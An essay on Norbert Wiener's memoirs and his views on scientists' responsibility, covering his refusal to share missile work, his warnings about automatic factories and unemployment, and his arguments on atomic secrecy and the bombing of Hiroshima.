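# Norbert Wiener's memoirs and his novel The Tempter on the responsibility of scientists, 1953–1959

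## The three books and what Ex-Prodigy says about a scholar's duty

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 until his death. He is known among mathematicians for his theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, and became known to the wider public after the Second World War as the founder of cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Between 1953 and 1959 he published two volumes of autobiography and a novel, which deal to differing degrees with what a scientist owes other people when a discovery can do harm.

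Wiener was a child prodigy. His father Leo had emigrated from Tsarist Russia and become a Harvard professor of Slavic languages without a university degree. Leo took him out of school at about seven and taught him at home. Wiener entered Tufts College at eleven, graduated at fourteen and took a Harvard doctorate in philosophy at eighteen. He then studied logic under Bertrand Russell and mathematics under G. H. Hardy at Cambridge in England.

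Wiener's main work in the Second World War was the anti-aircraft predictor. A shell took many seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner needed an estimate of where the bomber would be by then. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated the observed track as a statistical series, a mixture of the true course and tracking errors. They looked for the rule that would forecast the aircraft's position from its past track with the smallest average squared error. In tests the method did little better than simpler ones, and the army never put it into service. But during the work Wiener noticed that pilot and gunner both steer by watching the results of their last movement and correcting for them, which engineers call feedback. He came to think that one theory could cover both nerves and machines, and he set it out in *Cybernetics* (1948), which made him famous despite its equations. By the time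 he turned to his memoirs, Hiroshima had been bombed and he had publicly refused to share his wartime work with a missile builder.

### The three books

*Ex-Prodigy* (Wiener, 1953) covers Wiener's life up to 1919. He dictated most of the first draft to his wife in 1951, while travelling in Europe and Mexico, and Simon and Schuster published the book in March 1953. He describes it as a study of an unusual education and of the years in which he worked through its effects, until he could think of himself as launched "both as a scholar and as a citizen of the world" (p. 3). He also wants to show where his leaning towards cybernetics came from (p. 8).

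*I Am a Mathematician*, which Doubleday published in March 1956, continues the story from MIT in 1919 into the 1950s. Its fourteenth chapter is titled "Moral Problems of a Scientist. The Atomic Bomb." In the preface, dated Washington's Birthday, 1955, Wiener asks why he spent two years on work that could add little to his standing as a scientist, and at first answers that he does not know (p. 10). He then admits to literary vanity and gives what he calls more important motives. He wanted to understand his own career and be at peace with it, and to pass that understanding on to young people entering science. He thought the public knew too little about how scientists live and the demands on them, and that he had a duty to explain. He also wanted to show in order how he had arrived at ideas he had published piecemeal.

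Random House published the novel, *The Tempter*, in 1959. It is about a company that takes over an inventor's idea. Wiener had already written some fiction about scientific matters, which he sharply distinguishes from science fiction in *Ex-Prodigy*. He thought science fiction had gone stale and that some of its writers had let charlatans use them as promoters (p. 84). Page numbers for both memoirs refer to the 1964 MIT Press paperback reissues.

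### Truth as an obligation of the profession

*Ex-Prodigy* is mostly about growing up and says little about the uses of inventions. The inventions in it are largely boyhood ones, such as a detector for radio signals made from iron filings and carbon powder (p. 105). But it does describe the duties that Wiener thought every scholar had, which he traces to his father.

Leo Wiener was a hard teacher. His algebra lessons began in an easy, conversational tone that lasted until his son's first mistake, and they often ended with Leo raging and Norbert in tears (pp. 67–68). Norbert resented this for the rest of his life, but he says his father's honesty and respect for the truth made it bearable (p. 71). That honesty also made Leo unwelcome among the established German scholars of language in Munich in 1913 and 1914, whom he contradicted without hesitation (pp. 198–199). At home, Leo would press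 his son for a verdict on some theory about the origin of words. Norbert did not know enough to judge, so he had to either pretend to agree or openly defy his father. He chose to defy him, because everything Leo had taught him forbade agreeing without conviction (pp. 123–124).

In Ex-Prodigy (pp. 73–74), Wiener writes that serving the truth is not primarily a matter of ethics, but that he and his father both felt it placed on them the greatest possible moral obligation. He says a scholar can no more give up intellectual honesty because it has become dangerous than a soldier can leave the front or a doctor can leave a city with the plague. The scholar has this duty because he chose the profession, and a person who had not chosen scholarship would not have it in this form.

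This duty does not settle what a scientist should do with a true result that can kill people. Taken alone, it would seem to count against withholding anything. Wiener does not claim to have had an answer as a young man. He says that his interest in science began with truth rather than with service to humanity, and that his present concern for a scientist's humanitarian duties came mainly from the moral problems of research in his own day (p. 73). The admission matters a good deal because, given his public record in 1953, he could easily have claimed to have held those convictions since childhood.

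Ex-Prodigy also discusses honesty outside scholarship. Wiener's mother hid from her children that the family was Jewish and spoke slightingly of Jews in front of them. He learned the truth at fifteen. Looking back, he objects that even a well-meant lie needs a whole policy of further deception to keep it up (p. 147). He also concludes that he could oppose prejudice against Jews with a clear conscience only if he opposed prejudice against every other group too. Otherwise he would be demanding special privilege (p. 155).

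The other episode is an experiment from his last year at Tufts, when Wiener led two or three students in tying off an artery of a guinea pig, without permission and with little or no anaesthetic. They botched the surgery and the animal died. His professor was indignant, but what stayed with Wiener was that he could give no account of his motives that would satisfy "the court of my own conscience" (p. 112). He had felt scientific curiosity, but also something he recognised as a taste for cruelty (p. 120). He draws no rule for research from this small case, but it shows him questioning why he had wanted to do an experiment.

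### Money, honours and position

Wiener distrusted rewards that tie a scholar to people with power. His main example is Abbott Lawrence Lowell, who became president of Harvard in 1909. Lowell raised the professors' pay, and Leo Wiener had reason to be grateful. According to Wiener, Lowell did it because he "wished them to be allies of the rich" (p. 125). Lowell also liked to say that government should use experts but keep them out of sight and leave the judging to gifted amateurs (p. 126). Wiener later describes the physiologist Lawrence Henderson as ranking the great business administrator about halfway between a pure scholar and God, and remarks that people who undervalue their own profession of learning rarely reach its heights (p. 166). At least some of the suspicion of administrators in Wiener's later writing on science began here, or he wanted his readers to think so.

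He was just as wary of honours. Tufts did not elect him to Phi Beta Kappa, the honour society for students, and he understood that the electors doubted whether a prodigy would come to anything. The society admitted him fifteen years later, when he no longer needed the encouragement. He decided that such bodies mostly honour people who already have honours, and felt "a certain moral duty" to stay out of the system. He gives this as one of his reasons for resigning from the National Academy of Sciences (pp. 116–117). He concedes that he has not refused honours consistently, because a refusal can hurt worthy groups.

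Wiener gives young scholars similar advice. He describes the doctoral thesis as a journeyman's test piece and says a man does his best work after finishing it, when his goal is the work itself rather than a position (p. 174). He also thinks no one should judge a thinker by his affiliations. At Göttingen in 1914, he was shocked when a fellow student objected to Russell's philosophy because Russell belonged to no school (p. 208). These passages describe the independence a scientist would need to refuse an employer or a government, though they don't concern weapons or factories.

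### The mathematician as "potential armorer"

Ex-Prodigy discusses the control of a dangerous power most fully in its passages on children. William James Sidis, another prodigy, entered Harvard at eleven after an intensive education by his father, a psychiatrist. He later broke down, turned against mathematics and made his living from routine calculation. Wiener does not join the general condemnation of the father (pp. 133–134), but he warns that the power to mould a mind is a power of death as well as of life. He compares it to a strong drug, whose dose a physician must know before giving it (p. 136).

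Some fifty pages later, Wiener treats mathematics as the drug. Hardy, whom he revered as his master, had argued in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that number theory was precious partly because it had no practical use. Wiener grants that it takes courage to turn away from military and commercial work, but he calls Hardy's position "pure escapism" (p. 189). Number theory, he argues, also helps in studying the telegraph, the telephone and the radio, and a mathematician's innocent motives do not change what other people can do with his results. Wiener concludes that an effective mathematician is likely to alter society whether he means to or not, and is dangerous as a "potential armorer" of a future scientific war. The mathematician has a duty to face this, however much he dislikes it (pp. 189–190).

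The first step has held up very well. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. The atomic bomb followed within five years, and since the 1970s number theory has supplied some of the ciphers that armies and banks rely on. Wiener is still a little unfair to Hardy, who did raise the question of war but got the forecast wrong.

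The conclusion is the weak point of Wiener's argument. If any theorem may one day help someone make weapons, knowing this doesn't help a mathematician decide which theorems to leave alone. Wiener asks him only to face the facts, and gives no rule here for withholding a result or refusing a client.

He had done an armorer's work himself by then. He came home from Europe during the First World War, and in 1918, at twenty-three, he went to the Aberdeen Proving Ground, the US Army's artillery range in Maryland. There he helped a group under the mathematician Oswald Veblen calculate range tables, which tell a gunner how high to point a gun for a given distance. After the war he worked briefly as a reporter on the *Boston Herald*, which dismissed him when he balked at writing in favour of a politician it was promoting. In 1919 he went to MIT. In the book's conclusion he returns to education. He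 thought an early start had added years of usefulness to his later life.

### Reception and reliability

Reviewers in 1953 took *Ex-Prodigy* mainly as a book about prodigies. Kirkus Reviews called it "astute and detached" and expected mostly intellectuals to buy it. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb (1953), writing in *Commentary*, began with the modern suspicion that a brilliant child must be either a monster or a neurotic, a suspicion Wiener had met at Tufts. Kirkus was cooler about the second volume, *I Am a Mathematician*. It admired the plain explanations of his scientific problems but found that the prodigy had turned into a "humdrum genius." It also thought his philosophical remarks "cavalier," above all those on the factories of the future, which are among the passages that bear most on responsibility.

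The best witness to the memoirs' reliability is Norman Levinson, a mathematician who met Wiener in 1933 and became his colleague at MIT. In *Wiener's Life*, Levinson judged them entirely honest and entirely subjective, too kind to some people and sometimes too harsh on others. Wiener resented his father's decision to move him from biology to philosophy, but Levinson thought it reasonable for a student who had failed at laboratory work. Wiener partly blamed the teaching for his trouble with a course at Cornell, but Levinson noted that a good textbook had been in print for several years. Levinson did support Wiener's account of the lessons with his father, recalling that forty years later Wiener's eyes would fill with tears when he was depressed and talked about them. Levinson also reported that Wiener doubted all his life, without good cause, whether American colleagues valued his work. That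 doubt may have colored complaints such as the one that Harvard's mathematicians would have none of him (p. 208).

Wiener's memory for facts outside his own life was fallible. He thinks that he read Kipling's *Puck of Pook's Hill* in an English newspaper in the cafés of Vienna in 1901 and adds that the dates are about right (p. 54), but the stories first appeared in 1906. He says that Sidis sued *The New Yorker* for libel over a mocking article and lost (p. 135). The claim that a federal appeals court rejected in 1940 was for invasion of privacy, and the magazine settled with Sidis in 1944. The error matters somewhat because Wiener bases part of a complaint about libel law on it (p. 178). The record partly supports him on Lowell, whom he treats as roughly as anyone in the book. He writes that the Harvard authorities began to think of a quota for Jews (p. 131), and Lowell proposed one in 1922.

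## When to withhold an invention and when to publicise its dangers

In *Ex-Prodigy* Wiener told mathematicians to face the possibility that their work might arm somebody, but he did not tell them when to refuse. Chapter 14 of *I Am a Mathematician* describes what he did when he had to decide for himself. He refused a missile builder, turned down a computing post in California and withdrew from a lecture at Harvard, yet he gave a lecture at Princeton on mathematics that he knew the military could use. He considered keeping quiet about the automatic factory, his term for a plant in which computing machines take over repetitive work and routine decisions, but decided to tell as many people about it as he could.

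### The missile letter

The missile builder, a research scientist at a large aircraft company, asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee, the government body that organised much American weapons research. Wiener refused. He sent his reply to the *Atlantic Monthly* on the advice of a colleague with a flair for journalism, and the magazine printed it as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). Wiener says in the memoir that he might have hesitated if he had seen how deeply this would commit him, while the colleague was committing himself to nothing. But he thinks he would have dismissed the hesitation as cowardice (pp. 296–297).

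The letter begins with the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously asks for it. Wiener argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made this custom unsafe. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they trusted least, and spreading knowledge of a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. If he did not want to "participate in the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples", he had to take responsibility for whom he told. He admitted that he was censoring his own ideas and that this might look arbitrary, but he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part. He did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

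He was wrong about missiles, because a guided missile can also shoot down a bomber, the job he had designed his own predictor for. The US Army had begun work on such a missile, the Nike, in 1945, and by 1954 was placing Nikes around American cities.

Wiener also conceded that the company could get the paper from the government, which owned it, and he told his correspondent to ask there. He wrote that he could therefore only protest "pro forma", and that he was glad the paper was hard to find because this gave him an occasion to raise the moral issue. He evidently did not expect his refusal to stop the missile.

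In the memoir, Wiener writes that the colleague wanted to know about his "newer work", which he was already reluctant to share because of what automatic factories might do to employment. The military purpose made him feel this "all the more strongly" (p. 296). But the letter is about an old wartime paper, and he does not mention factories in it. By 1955 he had probably conflated two separate worries.

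### Princeton, California and Harvard

Around the same time, Wiener had agreed to speak at two meetings. The first, in December 1946, was part of Princeton's bicentennial. He spoke on prediction theory, the mathematics behind the predictor, and knew that the armed forces could eventually use it. He says he relied on the abstractness of his talk and the "natural inertia" of many colleagues to prevent any immediate military use (p. 297). At best, this would delay such use. His reliance on abstractness is also hard to reconcile with his later argument against Hardy in *Ex-Prodigy*, where he denied that abstract work frees a mathematician from moral responsibility.

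The California offer came through an acquaintance who had taught at MIT and gone back to the University of California. Without asking Wiener, this acquaintance had been recommending him as head of, or consultant to, a project on mechanical computation. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, was to run the project, but Wiener was sure that the armed forces would take up all its capacity for years. He disliked this military purpose, and he also disliked the secrecy, the police examination of his opinions and the administrative duties, which he thought would have broken him down within a few months. With the *Atlantic* letter in print he felt he had "no alternative but to say no", though he adds that he would probably have refused anyway, since he did not fancy himself as an administrator (pp. 297–298).

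Wiener then remembered that he had promised to speak at Harvard on computing machines. According to *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947), Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance sponsored the meeting, and 336 people from universities, industry and government came. Howard Aiken, who had designed Harvard's Mark I calculator, organised it. About two weeks beforehand, Wiener told Aiken that he could not accept one military association and reject another, and asked to be released from the talk. Wiener understood that Aiken had time to take his name off the list. Aiken instead crossed it out on the printed programmes, which went to participants and the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether this had to do with the *Atlantic* letter, and he said it did. Aiken concluded that Wiener had plotted to discredit him. Wiener replies in the memoir that nobody would have noticed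 his absence if Aiken had not crossed him out so visibly (pp. 298–299).

The public letter led to the California refusal, which led to the one at Harvard. Having stated a principle in a national magazine, Wiener could not easily make exceptions for an offer that was only half military or for a single lecture. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) follows the historian Ronald Kline in noting that Wiener refused Defense Department grants and was therefore left out as military-funded laboratories, one of them at MIT, took up cybernetics.

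The dates in the memoir are wrong. Wiener places this "complex of events" in the fall of 1944 (p. 295) and finishes telling it before he reaches Hiroshima (p. 299), which he treats as a later and greater shock. But in the letter itself he names Hiroshima and gives the bomb as his reason for turning against military work. The French scholar Triclot cites the letter from the *Atlantic* of January 1947, and the Harvard meeting ran from 7 to 10 January 1947, so Wiener must have refused the California post around Christmas 1946. The memoir's earlier date makes him appear to have turned against military work on his own foresight, before the bomb fell.

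Wiener may have begun to worry about factories before 1944. He recalled in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) that by 1940 he was already convinced that the automatic factory was on the horizon, and that he told the engineer Vannevar Bush so.

### From secrecy to publicity

In the 1954 text of that book, Wiener describes an automatic factory controlled by a computing machine (pp. 154–159). The machine receives readings on the state of the work from photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments, and drives motors, valves and clutches in response. The instruments then measure the result so that the machine can correct itself. An engineer can give it a new task by changing the tape that carries its instructions, leaving most of the machine unchanged. The largest computers of the day cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Wiener thought that one good enough for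 a factory would cost a few thousand if made in moderate numbers. He expected it to take over much clerical work as well.

In the memoir, Wiener begins his argument with the people such a machine would replace. He describes a worker who pastes labels on tin cans. The worker checks that he has the right stack, moistens the label, puts it in the correct place and turns to the next can (p. 311). An engineer can specify each of these motions in advance, so a machine can perform them. The factory would still need people to plan its operations and repair it, but those jobs are different and require more skill. If the change came haphazardly, Wiener feared "the greatest period of unemployment we have yet seen". He thought people could avoid this, but only by thinking hard before the change arrived (p. 296).

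Wiener then considered keeping his work secret. The government claimed a right to secrecy, and he thought a scientist might have a similar right over his own ideas. After "toying with the notion for some time" he decided that suppression was impossible, because the ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself". Others would arrive at them, and would very possibly have less to say about their philosophical meaning and social dangers. He writes that he could not get off the back of this bronco, so he had to ride it, and he went from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity" (p. 308).

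The claim that others would develop the same inventions is the best supported part of Wiener's case. When he visited England in 1946, he found Manchester among the leaders in high-speed computing. At the National Physical Laboratory, Alan Turing was combining mathematical logic and electronics much as Claude Shannon had in the United States (p. 315). Wiener's silence would not have held back computing by much, but that alone does not justify speaking. His argument also requires that others would say less about the dangers, and that people who heard the warning would act on it. He offers no evidence that others would say less. As evidence that people would act, he points to what happened when he spoke.

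Wiener had published a bleaker version of the argument in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), an extract from *Cybernetics*. He wrote that suppression would only leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He wanted a large public to understand where the work was leading, and he advised scientists to work only on subjects far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. He does not repeat that advice when he makes the argument in the memoir.

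### Unions, managers and India

Wiener went to the trade unions first, since their members had the most to lose. In the mid-1940s, friends directed him to an intellectual adviser with little authority among union people and to a high official of the typographers' union. Both were friendly, but neither passed his ideas on to the workers. His English friends had warned him that union officials came too directly from the workbench and were too busy with the daily problems of the shop to think about the future of their craft (pp. 308–309).

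He had more success with Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. In the memoir he says only that they were in repeated contact, and that Reuther understood the problem and was willing to publicise it in the union's journals. Wiener wrote in his August 1949 letter to Reuther, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, that a leading corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He could have recommended a small, cheap, fast computer connected to instruments and motors, which he thought would lead to a car assembly line without employees. He "turned down unconditionally" the request, although he expected other people to urge such an obvious method on the company before long.

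Wiener told Reuther that refusing was not enough, and offered to back either of two policies loyally and without payment. The union could get ahead of the corporations by helping to make the machines and securing the profits for an organisation that served labour, or it might decide that "complete suppression" was best. If the union did nothing, Wiener would probably have to look for a company with a liberal and honest labour policy and give it his ideas, though he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of them.

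In the memoir, Wiener decides that suppression is impossible and never comes back to it. Yet in 1949, with *Cybernetics* already in print, he was still prepared to support it if a union asked him to, while warning Reuther that the ideas were "very much in the air". He seems to have thought that the choice belonged partly to the people whose jobs were at stake. That is a better reason for going to a union than the one in the memoir, which is only that its members would be the most interested.

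The *New York Times* commissioned an essay from Wiener in 1949 on the coming machine age. According to io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*, the paper kept asking for rewrites and did not run the essay in his lifetime.

Wiener was surprised that managers listened to him. He says he spoke to the Society for the Advancement of Management in the winter of 1949, and that senior managers, including a Remington Rand executive, supported him on both the technical possibilities and the social problems (p. 309). The date is probably a year or more too early. In *Come the Revolution*, Time's report of what was almost certainly the same dinner, a Remington Rand vice president describes UNIVAC as his company's new computer, but Remington Rand did not buy the makers of UNIVAC until February 1950. Wiener also says in the 1954 text of *The Human Use of Human Beings*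 that his two big meetings with managers took place after the first edition of 1950.

The vice president supported only part of what Wiener had said. He told the dinner guests that UNIVAC could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in forty minutes. But he also said that people accept a new tool gradually and that the change had never been sudden, whereas Wiener feared a sudden change. According to Time, the speaker who agreed with Wiener was Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration. Gulick estimated that machines would replace some 7.5 million workers within ten years, and told management and government to look sharp.

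In December 1952 Wiener spoke again, at a symposium of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The audience was larger and, he thought, far more aware of the social side. People discussed how to turn repetitive workers into repairmen and junior engineers, and how everyone would use the new leisure. He heard "hard-boiled engineering administrators" talk like William Morris, the Victorian socialist and craftsman (pp. 309–310).

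By 1955 he was cautiously hopeful, partly because of these meetings. Large-scale immigration had ended soon after the First World War, and he thought that the grandchildren of the last immigrants would not accept dead-end factory jobs. He says the telephone companies had adopted automatic switching for a similar reason, since manual switching might have come to require every girl who finished high school. The armed forces were also training many young men as technicians, and those who could maintain radar sets could learn to maintain automatic factories. He concluded that the automatic factory had quite possibly, though not certainly, come at the right time, and he was proud that his early warnings might have helped (pp. 312–313).

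This differs greatly from *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the 1954 edition Wiener still predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the thirties "seem a pleasant joke" (p. 162), and added only that he was less thoroughly pessimistic than before. He expected the new machines to become established in ten to twenty years, or in under five if there was a major war. The slump did not come in that time. Annual unemployment in the United States stayed below seven per cent throughout the 1950s and 1960s. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980), reviewing a book about Wiener, wrote that Wiener had expected automatic factories to replace most manual labour before 1970, and had worried about unemployment but offered few concrete proposals. McCarthy is right about the timing but a little hard on the proposals, since the plan for a union to own a share of the machines was quite concrete.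 Because the machines came more slowly than Wiener expected, nobody can tell whether his warnings did any good.

Wiener recommended the automatic factory for India almost without reservation. After a lecture tour there in 1953, he wrote that the country had excellent scientists and an unlimited supply of unskilled labour but few skilled technicians. He argued that ordinary industrialisation would put the unskilled into factories and add the misery of nineteenth-century Manchester to that of the Indian village. An automatic factory needs only scientist-engineers and a small group of skilled maintenance workers. Wiener thought India could train these within decades, but would need most of a century to produce a large class of factory hands who earned a half-decent living. He admitted he might be wrong and asked only that India consider the idea (pp. 354–356). He says that misery comes more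 from a lack of goods than from unemployment, but does not explain how villagers without wages would buy what the factories made.

### Does the argument excuse too much?

Wiener argued that hiding his ideas would not work because they would probably reappear anyway. His argument does not excuse a missile engineer who says that someone else would take the job if he refused it. That excuse assumes people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, which Wiener clearly did not believe. The aircraft company could get his paper from the government and the corporation could get its advice from another engineer, but he refused them both. He wanted to avoid taking part in a harmful use of his work, and he could do that even when he could not prevent the use.

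Wiener's refusal to help with missiles is therefore consistent with his public warnings about automatic factories. He also had good reason to say more about factories, though he does not state it explicitly. A union that hears about automatic machines can bargain over them, and a manager can retrain workers, but publishing a missile's control equations does not protect civilians.

Participation is hard to define when the help is indirect. Within weeks of refusing the missile builder, Wiener lectured at Princeton on prediction. The paper he had refused to send was almost certainly his wartime report on the same subject, which he published as a book in 1949. He had promised to withhold only future work, so he broke no promise, but any missile company could now buy a copy. A writer for the socialist weekly *Labor Action* had already raised this problem in the spring of 1947. Fenwick (1947),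 in *Pure Science*, called the refusal honourable but asked whether withholding some results did not mean withholding all new ones, since nobody can tell what the military will find useful later.

Wiener never says directly when a scientist should withhold an invention and when to publicise its dangers. In practice he decided by who was asking and what they wanted the work for, more than by what the work contained. This rule is usable and spares a scientist from having to guess how every theorem will be used, but it does little to keep dangerous knowledge from anyone. Wiener did not apply it strictly either. In his letter to Reuther, he argued that if he merely stood aside, his ideas would fall to people less friendly to labour. He gave this as a reason for possibly working with a decent company, though many people have taken doubtful jobs on the same reasoning.

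Wiener also overlooked the value of delay. At Princeton he was content to slow the military down. With factories, he thought the danger lay mostly in the speed of the change, so a few extra years would have helped workers and managers prepare. Yet in the memoir he asks only whether he could suppress the ideas for good, and drops the plan when he sees that he could not. He may still have been right to drop it, since Turing, Shannon and others were also at work and he could have delayed the ideas very little by keeping silent.

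### The kind of harm

Unemployment and missile attack are both harms that machines do to other people while serving their owners as intended. Wiener also worried that a machine might carry out a purpose its owners did not really want. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory (p. 185). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, his essay in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that a machine that had learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, and might act too fast for anyone to step in. He wrote that people had better be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired. Wiener does not raise this worry in Chapter 14 of the memoir, where the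 machines do what their owners want. He does attack gadgeteers there, his word for people who want to see a device work and give little thought to what it does to others (p. 305), but his complaint is about the people and their motives.

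## The atomic bomb and who decides how science is used

Wiener could choose whom to help with his own ideas, but he had no say over the atomic bomb. Chapter 14 of *I Am a Mathematician* opens with the small chance he had to work on it. During the war Vannevar Bush called him to Washington and told him the chemist Harold Urey wanted his help. Urey was working at Columbia University on separating the isotopes of uranium, forms of the element that differ slightly in weight. Wiener went to New York, but he did not see himself as specially qualified, and he was busy with his anti-aircraft predictor. He showed no enthusiasm, though he did not refuse, and he heard nothing more. He thinks he may not have been cleared for the work anyway (pp. 293–294).

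Several of Wiener's young associates later joined the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build the bomb, and talked about it with "a rather disconcerting freedom". He gathered that they were calculating how uranium passed through a long chain of diffusion stages, each of which separated the isotopes slightly. He suspected that most of this computing was a waste of money. When each stage changes so little, a mathematician can treat the chain as continuous and replace the many equations with a single partial differential equation (pp. 294–295). The point is sound in general, but he admits he knew none of the details. He also describes the uranium as a liquid, whereas Urey's group worked with a gas.

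Looking back, Wiener was "most happy to have had no share in the responsibility" for the bomb (p. 295). He had done little to earn this relief. He had passed over the bomb because he was busy with another weapon, and he says that the moral problem of warfare had not yet concerned him directly. He was harder on himself in October 1945, when he wrote to Giorgio de Santillana, a historian of science at MIT, that his conscience had troubled him since the bomb fell, because his own war work belonged to a larger whole that others were using in ways he disapproved of. He could have defended his work on the predictor as meant to protect cities from bombers, but he does not do so in the memoir.

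### What Hiroshima changed

The bombing startled Wiener but did not surprise him. He had hoped that something in the bomb would fail at the last minute (p. 299). He was glad that the war ended without an invasion of Japan, and he assumes that the bomb ended it. But he thought that Americans, especially soldiers, saw a war as a football game with a final score. To him it mattered more that everybody would now have to live with this weapon. Earlier wars had ruined one country or civilisation at a time, leaving other peoples to carry on.

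Thinking about the long run can also support using the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Arthur Compton argued in June 1945 that using it would probably save many lives, and that if nobody used it in the war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect.

Wiener argued that until 1945 no government could fight a great war without the prolonged effort of millions of people. The bomb programme was expensive, but its cost per person killed was low, so "a limited group of a few thousand people" could now threaten millions at little immediate risk to themselves. This moved war, at least potentially, from national effort to "private conspiracy". He thought the change especially dangerous for the United States because he regarded its likely enemy, the Soviet government, as conspiratorial by nature (pp. 300–301).

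Building the bomb took far more than a few thousand people. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, who had to find the money, put the workforce at 120,000 and the spending so far at 1.2 billion dollars in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). But he also reported that members of Congress were growing restless because they could find out nothing officially about the project. Apart from a few leaders, the people who approved the money did not know what it was for, which is rather close to what Wiener meant by conspiracy. Wiener is less convincing about the lack of risk. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by the time he was writing, anyone who attacked it with nuclear weapons had to expect nuclear retaliation.

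He also believed that the attack on Japan had pushed every rival into building a bomb. Rivals learned from it that their independence now depended on having one, and their physicists learned that the research would not be in vain (pp. 301–302). In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener calls the fact that a bomb was possible the one atomic secret the Americans might have kept, since a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to solving it. Rivals would also spy. He accepted that Americans had to resist this, but he said in print in 1956 that Americans in the Russians' place would have done the same and would have treated a Fuchs or the Rosenbergs as national heroes. Klaus Fuchs had passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to Moscow, and the United States had executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953.

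Fuchs is also a difficulty for the argument, because he and other spies had told the Soviet government about the bomb before Hiroshima. It had already begun its own project during the war, though the bombing made that project far more urgent.

Wiener also complains that officials rejected a demonstration of the bomb, although a demonstration would have given away the same secret. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed one in *The Franck Report*, written at the project's Chicago laboratory, but warned that without an international agreement the arms race would start in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration. They wanted a demonstration as a step towards international control. If control was hopeless, they thought the United States would do better to keep other countries uncertain about the bomb for as long as it could.

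### How long a secret can last

Wiener used the term administrators of science for those who directed large research programmes and decided how the results were used. Some of them said it would be many years before any enemy could copy American know-how. Wiener did not take this seriously. He knew several of these "popes and cardinals of applied science" and thought they underrated foreigners, particularly non-Europeans (p. 301).

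He was right about the timing, though not all officials were so complacent. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought that the Soviet Union might need twenty years. But Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told Truman in April 1945 that it was "practically certain" the United States could not keep its position indefinitely (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). Franck and colleagues estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

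Wiener's own argument about secrets starts from army ciphers. Soldiers know that an enemy with enough time and a good enough reason can break any cipher, so they have ciphers meant to last an hour, a day, a week or perhaps a year, but never for ever (p. 302). Secrecy also harms the side that uses it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he points out that if an officer needs a whole day to decipher a battle plan, the delay may do more harm than a leak. During the war, an equation he had helped to solve came up in three military projects whose researchers could not consult one another, and by his estimate the repeated work wasted at least six months.

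A fact about nature is even harder to protect than a cipher, because a rival who cannot steal it can discover it by experiment. Wiener also thought it unrealistic, with a prize as great as the bomb, to expect that no scientist would ever reveal the secret out of conviction or under pressure. He concluded that secrecy was "at once very necessary and, in the long run, quite impossible", and that a country should not rely on it as its main protection (p. 303).

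Yet even temporary secrecy can be useful, just as a cipher is useful if it holds until the battle ends. A government could use four years of monopoly to negotiate, for example, or to move its industry out of the big cities, a step Franck and colleagues wanted experts to study. Wiener also overestimated what knowledge alone would make possible. He wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that scientists almost anywhere could repeat the work within a few years. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are much harder to obtain than knowledge of the physics.

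### Why the United States used the bomb

Wiener suspected the motives of the people in charge of the bomb. They had spent billions of dollars and would have to justify it to Congress after the war. They could do so if the bomb had helped to end the war, but if they had nothing to show, or had only demonstrated the bomb to the Japanese, a new administration might ruin them. He thought that their personal interests pressed them to use the bomb "with its full killing power" as strongly as patriotism did (pp. 304–305).

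There was pressure from Congress. Patterson reported that one congressman, Engel, was threatening to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of the costs and taking two senators and two congressmen round the main plants, but did not suggest that a successful bomb would settle the matter. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, described the purpose of the bomb as winning the war sooner and saving American lives and treasure. This does not clear anyone, since an official would hardly mention a worry about his career in such a memorandum. Wiener can therefore point to an interest that these men had, but not to evidence that it decided anything. The question of money had also come up inside the project, and Franck and colleagues answered that Americans would understand a weapon kept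 only for extreme emergencies, since they already disapproved of using the country's large stocks of poison gas.

"Behind all this", Wiener writes, he "sensed the desires of the gadgeteer to see the wheels go round" (p. 305). He names nobody, and his only evidence is that he had met such people. He could have quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who told a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it. This desire helps explain why people build a weapon more than why a government drops one on a city.

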